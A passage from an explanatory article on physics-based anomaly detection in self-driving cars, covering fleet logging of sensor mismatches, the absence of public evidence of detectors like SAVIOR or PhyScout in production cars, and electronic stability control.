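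Physical checks could still be easier to introduce under the fleet requirement than as a trigger for emergency braking. A false alarm that only adds a line to a log does no harm, so the threshold can be much lower. If ten cars record the same mismatch between satellite position and wheel speed at one junction, the manufacturer can look for a transmitter or a reception problem there. If the mismatch appears only in cars with a particular software version, the cause may be an unknown flaw. Such a log could help the manufacturer discover a zero-day, although it would not protect the first car attacked.

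### Use in production cars

No public evidence shows that a production car used a detector like SAVIOR, PhyScout or PhySense as a security measure by late 2026. The published tests used simulators, recordings, drones, model cars and a few full-size vehicles under researchers' control. Ghosh and colleagues cite a review of 203 studies of anomaly detection in connected and self-driving vehicles, which found a shortage of data from real deployments. Work from only nine of the studies was openly available. Robotaxi companies may use such checks privately, but outsiders cannot confirm it.

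Many cars already make this basic comparison to stay stable on slippery roads. Electronic stability control compares the driver's steering with the car's measured rate of turn, and brakes individual wheels when the car starts to skid. Engineers did not design it to resist attacks, and it may take its readings from the same network that an intruder has entered.
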